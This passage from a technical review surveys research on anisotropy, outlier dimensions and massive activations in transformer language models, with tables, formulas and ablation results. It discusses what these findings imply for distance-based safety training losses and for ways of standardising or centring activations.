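| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 30% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In XLNet's final layer, dimension 667 has an average value of 180. The others average −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77, so that one dimension accounts for about 99% of an activation's squared length. In BERT's layer 11, the cosine over 767 dimensions barely predicts the cosine over all 768. Removing five dimensions instead of three did not change the reported figures for the transformers. The effect occurs in the later layers. In the fixed vectors that GPT-2, BERT and XLNet start from, the $r^2$ between cosines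 computed with and without the removed dimensions stays above 0.99.

GPT-2's layer 11 contains both kinds of outlier from the previous section. The top dimension contributes over a quarter of the average cosine, but removing it preserves 97% of the variation, so it behaves much like the constant 30. Removing the next two cuts $r^2$ to 0.352, so at least one of them must vary a lot from token to token.

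Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis with Euclidean distance, which most of the losses in this field use, and reached similar conclusions. The outlier dimensions they found have both a large mean and a large variance, and subtracting one activation from another cancels only the mean.

They then tested whether the same dimensions affect the model's output. In each of the last four layers, they set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, using KL divergence over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2, zeroing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. In BERT, the gap between a dimension's contribution to cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller. Outlier dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, but by much less than their share of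 cosine similarity would suggest.

Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a dimension by setting its gain and bias in the normalisation step to zero, which limits this result. The gain and bias apply only after the step has rescaled the other 767 dimensions by a standard deviation that includes the outlier, so the experiment leaves that indirect influence in place. Later experiments found that deleting large values from the residual stream itself can be far more damaging.

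The outlier dimensions mostly reflect position and punctuation. In all four models, they take special values at the first token, at full stops, or at both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two texts have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. In RoBERTa, the average for tokens elsewhere is 0.564. A loss that compares two prompts could therefore be large because one has a full stop where the other has a comma.

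Standardising the activations recovered much of the information about word meaning that raw cosines had hidden. Timkey and van Schijndel took 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity, averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences, and checked how well the cosines ranked the pairs. Standardised activations agreed with the human ratings better than raw ones in every layer except the early layers of BERT. The last layers, which had looked poor before, now did about as well as the middle ones or better. Replacing each value with its rank also helped in every layer, though often less. Removing the mean and the top seven principal components generally worked but failed in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. However, word similarity is a much easier target than deception or hazardous knowledge, and a better similarity score may not make a better training loss.

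### Competing accounts of the cone

Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that the cone is an artefact of cosine's sensitivity to a few dimensions. They present this as compatible with the work of Cai and colleagues (2021), who reduced activations to three principal components and found cones as well as separate clusters that were each evenly spread inside. Both accounts can be true, because clusters may sit far from the origin along a few coordinates and still be evenly spread inside. The average cosine would then mostly reflect the clusters' positions.

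In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) investigated why the offset exists. The standard explanation, from Gao and colleagues (2019) and Biś and colleagues (2021), was that training a model to predict the next token repeatedly pushes the vectors of rare tokens in the same direction, which shifts the whole space. If so, models that read single characters or bytes should largely avoid the offset, since they have few rare symbols.

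Godey and colleagues measured average cosine in several character-based and byte-based models and found substantial anisotropy in at least one layer of each. Models that both read and predict characters or bytes seemed to be even more anisotropic. Speech models were also anisotropic, with an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer of every model tested. Most image models built on convolutions, an older design without attention, had almost no anisotropy.

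Godey and colleagues' explanation of anisotropy starts with attention. A token attends to others according to the dot products between its query vector and their key vectors. Large dot products let attention focus sharply on a few tokens, and giving all queries and all keys a shared offset is one way to produce them. Godey and colleagues fed inputs with an artificial offset into a single BERT block with untrained, random weights. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs, whatever the size of the offset, and attention became sharper as the offset grew. Across checkpoints from a BERT training run, the average query and the average key drifted along a common line, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones, while attention sharpened.

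That makes a decent case for a tendency, but "inherent" is too strong, because training can evidently counteract whatever pushes transformers toward a cone. Two of the image transformers in the same study, MiT and ViT, have little or no anisotropy as measured by average cosine. A few models, including the speech model HuBERT, also show no link across layers between the size of the offset and the average cosine. Machina and Mercer found in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024) that the larger Pythia models, which are ordinary language models, have activations that are close to isotropic.

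For a safety loss, the cause of anisotropy matters less than how it is distributed across dimensions. Godey and colleagues report only averages over all dimensions, so their results are compatible with either a single dominant dimension, as in XLNet, or an offset spread over hundreds.

### Why average cosine and IsoScore can disagree

Part of the confusion comes from the measures. IsoScore, which Rudman and colleagues proposed in 2022, ignores the mean and looks only at how evenly the variance is spread. Its published definition simplifies to

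$$\mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{P-1}{d-1}, \qquad P = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along principal component $k$. $P$ is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. If all $d$ components have equal variance, $P = d$ and the score is 1; if one component has all the variance, the score is 0.

Apply both measures to the invented activations from the previous section, with 999 ordinary dimensions and one odd one:

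| Odd dimension | Average cosine | IsoScore | Share of expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 | 0.78 | 0.999 | 0% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 20 | 0 | 0.002 | 62% |

The activations in the top row are highly anisotropic by average cosine but not by IsoScore, and the reverse is true for those in the bottom row. IsoScore is the better indicator of distortion in a loss based on the squared distance between two activations. The offset also affects a cosine loss or a loss that pulls activations toward a fixed point, but IsoScore cannot detect it.

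The same thing happened in real models when Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted the mean from the final-layer activations of GPT-2 and XLNet. The activations became more isotropic by average cosine, but one to three dimensions still largely determined the differences between pairs. Biś and colleagues had reported that subtracting the mean makes activations almost perfectly isotropic. By average cosine, subtracting the mean produces this result whatever the shape of the distribution, so the result is weak evidence that the outlier dimensions are gone.

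### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied activations that are extreme at only a few tokens, unlike outlier dimensions, which are unusual across most tokens. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations, of which at most four are extreme. The largest was 2,622, compared with a median magnitude of 0.2. The maximum was 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B and more than 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B.

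Massive activations occur in the same few dimensions for every text. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token. In Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and LLaMA2-70B they also occur at other delimiters and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of". A loss that skips the first token would therefore avoid them in LLaMA2-13B but not in Mistral-7B, a common test model for safety methods.

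The outliers also persist across layers. In LLaMA2-7B they appear abruptly after layer 2, stay nearly constant and start to shrink at about layer 30 of 32. Most of the safety methods use a middle layer, which will almost certainly contain them.

Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether massive activations occur in the outlier dimensions that engineers already knew from work on compression. Under a definition that requires large activations in many layers and at many tokens, LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier dimensions and LLaMA2-13B has 25. None of them has massive activations, so removing the outlier dimensions does not remove the dimensions with massive activations, or vice versa.

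The values are so stable that Sun, Chen and colleagues describe them as constants. Across 100 texts, the largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. For a squared distance, though, variation counts in absolute terms. Suppose each of the other 4,094 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.6, the highest figure they give for an ordinary position. The two massive dimensions would still supply about 95% of the expected squared distance between two such tokens from unrelated texts. (A first token that both texts share still cancels.)

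#### How they arise

Two studies from 2026 trace massive activations to one or two early layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* locates the starting layer in ten models. For example, massive activations start at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. In the other study, Sun, Canziani and colleagues also identify layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, where layer 5 contributes too.

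Sun, Canziani and colleagues also worked out the mechanism in LLaMA2-7B. In the layer where the values appear, the MLP acts on these tokens approximately as a squaring device. If $\tilde h$ is the normalised activation that enters the MLP, its output in an affected dimension $k$ is about

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $s$ is a particular direction and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number. Few tokens point along $s$, so the output is usually modest. When one does, the result is enormous. The affected dimensions share nearly the same $s$, which explains why they spike together and in fixed proportions. Later layers write values that are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller into those dimensions, so the spike survives until a late layer cancels it.

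*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that in Qwen3-4B, the first token's activation points in nearly the same direction for different inputs and keeps that direction through the middle layers. The token's activation therefore carries little information about the text. Yousefpour and colleagues' method rewards the model for giving similar activations to different harmful requests. At a token like this, the cosine similarity is already close to its maximum before training, so the reward provides almost no training signal.

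#### Attention sinks

Massive activations usually occur at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. In LLaMA2-7B, attention from layer 3 onwards concentrates on the two tokens with massive activations. These two tokens contribute nearly the same value to every other token, which amounts to adding a constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues argued that models learn massive activations to supply this constant, because standard attention has no built-in one.

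"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" tests whether models develop massive activations to give attention heads a constant to attend to. It compares three small GPT-2 models: a standard one, one with an extra sink token at the start of the text, and one with an extra learned key and value in every attention head, which provides a constant without using up a token. The model with the extra key and value performed as well as the standard one and had no massive activations. Adding the sink token did not remove them.

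Later work suggests a weaker connection between attention sinks and massive activations. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports a strong attention sink alongside much shorter activations, so a sink does not need a massive activation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the overlap to normalising each layer's input but not the running sum. In their experiments, changing the normalisation suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place, and they could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* argues that sinks result from the first token's rigid activations. That may well be how sinks form in existing models, but the experiments show that they can also form in other ways.

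### A mean direction behind most large values

In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each of the largest 0.1% of activation values in Qwen3-0.6B came from the average activation $\mu$. For a value $X_{ij}$ at token $i$ and dimension $j$, they computed this share as $\mu_j^2 / X_{ij}^2$. It was negligible early in training, but late in training its median in deep layers was about 95%.

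The offset as a whole grew as well. Cao and colleagues track the ratio

$$R = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|h\|^2}}$$

whose square is the approximation for average cosine from the previous section. It generally rose during training, most clearly in early and middle layers. They also found that the mean has a cosine of nearly 0.99 with the leading singular direction of the activations. They computed that direction without centring first, so the agreement mainly confirms that the offset is large. It does not show that activations vary most along the mean.

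This result concerns persistent outlier dimensions and is weak evidence about massive activations. Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 dimensions, so the top 0.1% is about one value per token. A value of 1,000 that occurs at one token in 512 adds about 2 to the mean of its dimension, so almost all of it would count as deviation from that mean.

If the finding holds more widely, self-other overlap and consistency training would be largely safe from large values that come from the mean, because these cancel when a loss subtracts one activation from another. RMU's fixed target and the circuit-breaker cosine would still be vulnerable. But Cao and colleagues analysed a single small model, and their most detailed measurements come from the input to an MLP, after normalisation has already shrunk very large values.

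### How much activation lengths vary

Additive steering has less effect on long activations than on short ones, so its effect is uneven if lengths differ much within a layer. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured this variation in length in eight models on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. For each layer, they divided the standard deviation of the last-token activation's length by its average.

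| Model | Layers 0–2 | Layer 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.072–0.134 | 0.017–0.080 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.084–0.123 | 0.035–0.081 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.108–0.165 | 0.021–0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.021–0.043 | 0.018–0.034 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.088–0.115 | 0.054–0.128 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.016–0.029 | 0.022–0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.061–0.084 | 0.005–0.072 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024–0.029 | 0.017–0.044 |

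From layer 3 onwards, the spread never exceeds 15% and is usually well below 10%. Within one layer, then, a steering vector of fixed size has a fairly even effect on the last token, as far as length goes. Equal lengths also bring the two distance measures together. If both activations have length $r$, then

$$\|h-h'\|^2 = 2r^2\,(1-\cos(h,h'))$$

and the two rank all pairs in the same order.

In the invented example where one dimension has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20, lengths would vary by about 37%, far more than in any of these models. A single dimension of that kind is therefore unlikely to dominate the distances between these last tokens, unless a large constant offset elsewhere makes every vector longer and hides the variation.

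None of this applies to the first token or to delimiters with massive activations, whose activation vectors are far longer. Adding a steering vector at every position will barely change these vectors after normalisation. TruthfulQA is also a fairly uniform set of short texts, and vector lengths could vary more across a mixture of code, dialogue and prose.

### Which current models have them

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, through 24 open models from eight families. They report that 20 of the models meet the usual criterion for massive activations. The count may be 18, because two of the 20 appear to fall short of the required 1,000 times the median. Their largest listed values are about 59 times the median for Gemma-2-2B and 740 times for Qwen3.5-27B.

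The table below lists some of the models, with the largest value in a representative layer and the median size of the values at the same token.

| Model | Largest value | Median at that token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.719 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,656 | 1.50 |
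| Gemma-3-27B (instruction-tuned) | 696,320 | 31.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43,008 | 5.94 |

Peak activations vary widely across models and don't consistently rise or fall with release date. They rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5, while they grew from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Within a family, larger models usually have larger peaks. Longer training seems to raise them slightly. In Ling-mini, the peak went from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. In 22 of the 24 models, the maximum was in the residual stream, where most of the safety losses measure distance. The maximum was never in the output of a single attention step, which self-other overlap uses.

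A safety result from one model family may therefore not transfer to another. An unweighted squared distance that works well in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could behave very differently in Gemma-3-27B, where the largest value is over 5,000 times as big.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

Chen and colleagues compared two pairs of similarly sized models. One model in each pair is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many small sub-networks. The mixture's peak was 23 times lower in one pair and 14 times lower in the other. Two pairs are weak evidence, and the models in a pair may differ in other ways. GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture of experts, and its peak is 43,008, so the design does not guarantee small values.

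#### Gated attention

A gate multiplies the output of attention by learned factors, so a head can switch off without sending its attention to a sink. Earlier work reported that gates can eliminate massive activations in standard transformers. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, tested this in hybrids, which replace most attention layers with linear attention, a form that needs less computation. They trained small hybrids from scratch and changed only the gates. Gates on the full attention layers made massive activations much smaller, but a weak peak remained throughout training. Removing the gates from the linear layers increased massive activations only moderately.

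Qwen3.5 is a hybrid with gated full attention, and its low peaks in Chen and colleagues' survey fit this result. Qwen3.5 also differs from Qwen3 in other ways, so the survey alone cannot identify the gates as the cause, but the controlled training runs make the gates a likely part of the explanation. Su and colleagues still found the pattern in all 12 public hybrids they examined, which range from 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters and include Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear.

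In a hybrid model, massive activations peak immediately before each full attention layer and fade between peaks if full attention layers are rare. In a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid that uses Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, massive activations in the layers between two peaks averaged 18% of the peak with one full attention layer in every 12, and 78% with one in every three. Moving a safety loss by a single layer could therefore change how much of the distance comes from massive activations. This is much less of a concern in a standard transformer, where massive activations stay at a plateau across many layers.

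#### Sink terms

A built-in sink does not always prevent very large activations. In GPT-OSS-20B, according to OpenAI's model card, each attention head has a learned term in its softmax, the step that turns scores into attention weights, so a head can leave part of its attention unused. The model's activations still reach 43,008. The successful GPT-2 variant of Sun, Chen and colleagues had a learned value as well as a learned key, so its heads could add a constant to the output, whereas GPT-OSS's term can only absorb attention. This may explain the difference, but the two models also differ greatly in size and training, and nobody has varied that one feature at GPT-OSS's scale.

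#### Optimisers

If Adam's separate scaling of each dimension helps to create outliers, as Anthropic tentatively suggested, a different optimiser should reduce them. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training*, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens using Muon, an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole. They also replaced RMSNorm's per-dimension gains with a single gain and added a learned projection after the token lookup. The resulting model had practically no outliers, which shows that they can be avoided at a realistic scale. However, most of the open models used in safety experiments, including the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, lack these changes.

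## Experiments that remove outlier dimensions

Whether to leave out the handful of dimensions that make up most of a distance depends on what they do in the model. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means setting a dimension to zero in a running model and measuring how much worse the model performs. Performance often drops severely. But zeroing a dimension removes its constant value as well as any information it carries about the text, and the constant cancels out of a squared distance. A dimension can therefore be vital to the model without adding anything useful to the distance.

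### Two dimensions in BERT

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for outliers in a model's weights. In BERT and its relatives, normalisation is the last step of each layer, so its gain and bias largely set the size of each dimension in the layer's output. Kovaleva and colleagues picked the dimensions whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such dimensions out of 768, numbers 308 and 381. Setting a dimension's gain and bias to zero in every layer removes it from the layer outputs throughout the model.

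The table shows the loss before and after removing the outlier dimensions. Each model did its own training task, such as guessing hidden words, except BART, which summarised news articles.

| Model | Dimensions zeroed | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 7.85 |
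| ELECTRA | 2 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| XLNet | 2 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| BART | 2 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

For BERT-base, this means the typical probability of the correct word falls from about 10% to about 1%. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions raised the loss of the BERT-type models by at most 0.04. RoBERTa completes "Ghostbusters was ___ on June 8" with "released", but with "never" after its two outlier dimensions are removed. Zeroing six dimensions at once raised the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of GPT-2 large more than 300-fold, although the model looks robust in the table.

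Removing the outlier dimensions does much less damage before fine-tuning than after it. When Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on a task and then removed both dimensions, its score for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing fell by 44 points, from 88.8. When they removed the dimensions before fine-tuning, the score fell by only 1.6 points, and no task lost more than 2.9. The rest of the network can apparently learn to work without the two dimensions, which suggests that it relied on them having a certain value, not on knowledge stored only in them. This is weak evidence, though, because even a BERT that starts with random weights learns these tasks fairly well from fine-tuning alone.

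### Frequent words and punctuation

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the BERT experiment over five fine-tuning runs. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5% to 58.4% when they removed dimensions 308 and 381, but did not change when they removed two random dimensions.

Their definition of an outlier dimension requires it to be both large and unusually harmful to remove. Size alone does not reliably identify the most important dimensions, because removing some large ones has little effect. In an image transformer, one dimension met the size criterion, but removing it alone lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on a 100-class image classification test.

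Puccetti and colleagues also found that the size of the value in each of the two BERT dimensions correlates with how often the token occurs in the training data. Removing both dimensions makes BERT guess common words more often and rare words less often. Punctuation and the markers that separate sentences normally act as attention sinks in many of BERT's attention heads, but this pattern vanishes after the removal in the example that Puccetti and colleagues plot.

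To test whether word frequency causes the outliers, they trained small BERT models from scratch and replaced many of the common words in one model's training text with random rare ones. Removing that model's worst outlier lowered its score by 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 for a model trained on normal text. The altered text also produced a weaker model, which may explain part of the gap. A third model, trained with about a tenth as many sentence markers, lost 31.8 points, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

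If the same held in the models that safety researchers use, the distance between two activations could mostly reflect how common the two words are. The prompt pairs for self-other overlap replace a very common pronoun with a much rarer name, such as Bob. Part of the difference between the activations could then come from word frequency rather than from how the model represents itself and others. This is a guess, because the evidence comes from BERT's full layer outputs, while self-other overlap uses the output of one attention step.

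### Zero or the mean

Write the value in dimension $i$ as a constant plus a deviation:

$$h_i = \mu_i + (h_i - \mu_i)$$

Zeroing an outlier dimension removes both its mean $\mu_i$ and the deviation from that mean. Setting the dimension to $\mu_i$ removes only the deviation, which is the only part that affects a squared distance between two activations. Replacing values with their mean is therefore the more informative test for such a distance.

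Sun, Chen and colleagues tried both setting massive activations to zero and setting them to their means, which they computed over 100 texts. They changed four values in LLaMA2-7B and two in LLaMA2-13B, only in the layer where the values first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
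| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of activations of ordinary size did not hurt performance. The models need the massive values to be present, but those values can be constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues found the same contrast in CLIP, an image model.

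This is one of the clearest cases of a misleading distance. By the earlier estimate, variation in LLaMA2-7B's two massive dimensions makes up about 95% of the expected squared distance between two such tokens from unrelated texts. Erasing that variation barely affects the model's predictions, so an unweighted squared loss on those tokens would mostly penalize differences that have little effect on what the model predicts. However, the result covers only a few tokens in two language models, tested on general text prediction and simple question answering. A rare behaviour such as deception could depend on the variation without noticeably affecting average performance on those tests.

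### Outliers that carry information

Some outlier dimensions clearly carry more information than a constant or a marker of common words, though the BERT and LLaMA2 results might suggest that none do.

In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) reversed the usual ablation by keeping one dimension and discarding the rest. They fine-tuned eight small models on five binary classification tasks, then classified each input by whether its value on the highest-variance dimension of the final sentence representation was above or below a threshold. With GPT-2, this rule was nearly as accurate as the full model, averaging 79.7% across tasks compared with 81.9%. On film review sentiment, it scored 91.7% compared with 91.8%.

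The average relative loss was 3% in GPT-2, but 16% in BERT and 19% in RoBERTa. Pythia-410M had no loss on one task and did worse than random guessing on another. Sometimes the information was in an outlier other than the largest. On a task that matched questions to answers, the relative loss of accuracy was 23% with BERT's largest outlier but only 0.6% with its fifth largest. Across all dimensions, higher variance strongly predicted better performance.

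In a fine-tuned GPT-2, a distance dominated by the top outlier would mostly reflect differences between the model's answers rather than noise. But fine-tuning may have put the answers in that dimension. GPT-2's three largest outliers were the same dimensions before and after fine-tuning, and their variance grew. This doesn't show that they held the same information in the pretrained model. The rule also shows only that one dimension is enough to predict the answer, and other dimensions may also hold it.

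#### Subject matter in Gemma and Qwen

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, studied newer models without task-specific fine-tuning. They zeroed one dimension at a time, in every layer after the input, and tested the models on 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The most harmful removal lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points for Gemma-2-2B and 51.3 points for Qwen3-8B.

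Those figures are too high as estimates, because they come from picking the worst of thousands of dimensions on only 50 questions, where one wrong answer costs two points. Roh and colleagues also ranked dimensions by average size on a separate set of 50 questions, which avoids the problem:

| Rank by size | Accuracy lost, Gemma-2-2B | Accuracy lost, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 points | 37.6 points |
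| 2 | 5.2 points | 49.9 points |
| 5 | 3.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |

Losing its second-largest dimension leaves Qwen3-8B at 23.4%, slightly below random guessing among four options.

Roh and colleagues argue that these dimensions detect subject matter. Gemma's dimension 334 is the largest for both biology and mathematics questions. In a biology question about lipids, its value is about 147 at "biology" and 148 at "lipids", but also 121 at an ordinary "the" and 2,044 at the marker that starts the text. Most of the value is therefore unrelated to biology. Roh and colleagues report no test that replaces the dimensions with their mean values, so the 11-point drop could come entirely from removing the constant part of those values.

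The evidence is better for smaller outliers. In biology questions, 73 of the 100 tokens that most strongly activate dimension 2106 are biological terms, such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation", while in mathematics questions most are general words. The dimension's variance is 80 on biology and 34 on mathematics. Dimension 1046 responds to numbers and symbols, and its variance is higher on mathematics (92) than on biology (60).

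Roh and colleagues also zeroed dimensions of the same rank chosen for a different, random subject. The dimension ranked tenth for a question's own subject cost 3.4 points, and the one ranked tenth for another subject cost 1.8. The gap is small, but it goes the same way at all five ranks tested. If large dimensions were only general-purpose constants, the choice of subject would not matter. (Roh and colleagues go on to steer the model through these dimensions alone.)

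An unlearning method that ignored dimension 2106 would thus discard a signal about biology. The loss might be small, since the dimension responds to biology in general and there is no sign that it separates dangerous knowledge from the biology taught in schools.

### Training a model to be less even

If outlier dimensions were mere clutter, fine-tuning should work better when it spreads the variance more evenly. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* tests this by adding a term to the loss:

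$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{IsoScore}^\star)$$

IsoScore* is a version of IsoScore that gives stable results on small batches. A positive $\lambda$ makes activations more even, and a negative one makes them less even. The experiments cover BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks each, with five random seeds. In 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, making activations less even during training led to higher scores than ordinary fine-tuning, usually by less than one point.

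That comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it was tuned over 24 combinations of two extra settings. The sign of $\lambda$ is more convincing, because the search covered three positive and three negative values and the best was negative in all 27 cases. If evenness made no difference, a positive value should have been best about half the time.

Other studies found that making representations more even helped. Timkey and van Schijndel standardised activations and got better agreement with human judgements of word similarity. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* cites earlier work in which removing the top principal components from Word2Vec and GloVe also improved agreement with human ratings. The paper cites Zhou and colleagues too, who evened out BERT's final activations before classification and saw minimal gains.

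These results conflict less than they seem to. The word-similarity studies adjust activations after the model has computed them, so they test a way of measuring similarity, whereas *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* changes the model itself. The tasks also differ. A classifier works best when each class forms a tight cluster, and Mickus and colleagues, cited in the same paper, argue mathematically that clustering is incompatible with an even spread. Some of the older work also did not test evenness. Penalising a high average cosine during fine-tuning, as Gao and colleagues had proposed, mostly shifted the mean in a single dimension and left IsoScore* below 0.01.

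A safety team could therefore reasonably standardise activations when computing a distance without training the model to spread its activations evenly across dimensions. The experiments cover only fine-tuning on three small models, so they don't show whether a large model trained this way from the start would perform any worse.

### Why the ablations seem to disagree

Timkey and van Schijndel found that zeroing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity hardly changed the output of GPT-2 or XLNet. Kovaleva and colleagues found that zeroing two dimensions raised XLNet's loss from 5.2 to 8.4, which does not necessarily contradict the first result.

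Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one dimension in one of the last four layers, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed theirs in every layer. This difference probably explains most of the gap between their results. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling BERT's outliers in only the last layer does not disrupt the model, and that the loss rises as they are disabled in more of the earlier layers. When a dimension is zeroed near the output, few later layers could depend on the missing value.

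The two groups also chose dimensions differently, one by contribution to cosine similarity and the other by weights and by the damage removal caused, so they may not have removed the same ones. They measured different things as well. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether a dimension's influence on the output matches its share of the cosine similarity. A dimension with a 99% share can have far less than 99% of the influence and still matter more than most other dimensions.

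Even if these experiments agreed perfectly, they would not show whether a model needs an outlier dimension's constant value or its variation around the mean, because they all set dimensions to zero. In LLaMA2, setting the dimension to zero is catastrophic but setting it to its mean is harmless, so the dimension supplies a constant. If both did harm, the deviations from the mean would matter, and a distance should count them. The ablations of outliers in BERT, XLNet, Gemma and Qwen cannot distinguish these two cases. Repeating them with means instead of zeros would take little compute and be far more useful to designers of a safety loss.

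### Deleting a dimension or leaving it out of a distance

Deleting a dimension changes everything the model computes afterwards and can sometimes have effects in unexpected places. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single dimension in the input to one MLP controls whether a token develops massive activations. Zeroing that dimension could presumably switch massive activations on or off elsewhere, with consequences like those in LLaMA2.

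Leaving a dimension out of a distance does not itself change the model, but during training the loss no longer penalises changes in that dimension. This could be serious in a retain term, which is meant to keep the model as it was. LLaMA2-7B still works when the normal variation in its largest massive activation, about 5% of the value, is removed, but it collapses when the activation is set to zero. The experiments do not show how far the activation can move toward zero before the model fails, and a retain term that ignored the dimension would not stop training from moving it that far.

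The same omission could help in a term that pushes activations away from their old positions, because it would block the shortcut to a right angle described earlier, in which one large constant changes sign and everything else stays the same. A method with both a push term and a retain term, such as circuit breakers, might do best to ignore a large constant dimension in the push term and keep it in the retain term. In a term that pulls two activations together, the omission risks leaving out content, because the activations could still differ in a dimension like 2106 and the loss would not measure the difference.

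For massive activations, it is better to drop the affected dimensions only at the tokens where the activations occur. This removes the distortion of the distance and keeps any information those dimensions carry at other tokens.

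## Tests of centring, standardising and whitening

The crudest way to stop a dimension from dominating a distance is to leave it out. Milder repairs rescale the activations first or use a distance formula that large values affect less. Researchers have mostly tested these repairs by checking whether the resulting distances match people's judgements of similarity or expose unusual inputs. Success on such a test does not show that a repair would improve a safety loss. Distances can rank pairs of texts correctly in a fixed model, which is all a similarity benchmark requires, without producing gradients that change the model's behaviour in the intended way.

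### The repairs and their formulas

Most of the repairs need a reference set, which is a sample of activations from the layer in question. It supplies the mean $\mu$, the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each dimension and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

Centring replaces $h$ with $h-\mu$, which affects cosine similarity but not Euclidean distance.

Scaling to unit length replaces $h$ with $h/\|h\|$ and needs no reference set. All token vectors then have the same length, so a token with a massive activation no longer outweighs the others in a sum of squared distances. The proportions between dimensions within each vector stay the same. The squared distance between two unit vectors is $2(1-\cos)$, so scaling without centring makes a Euclidean loss as sensitive to the offset as a cosine loss.

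Standardising gives every stored dimension a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 but leaves the correlations between dimensions:

$$h_i \mapsto \frac{h_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

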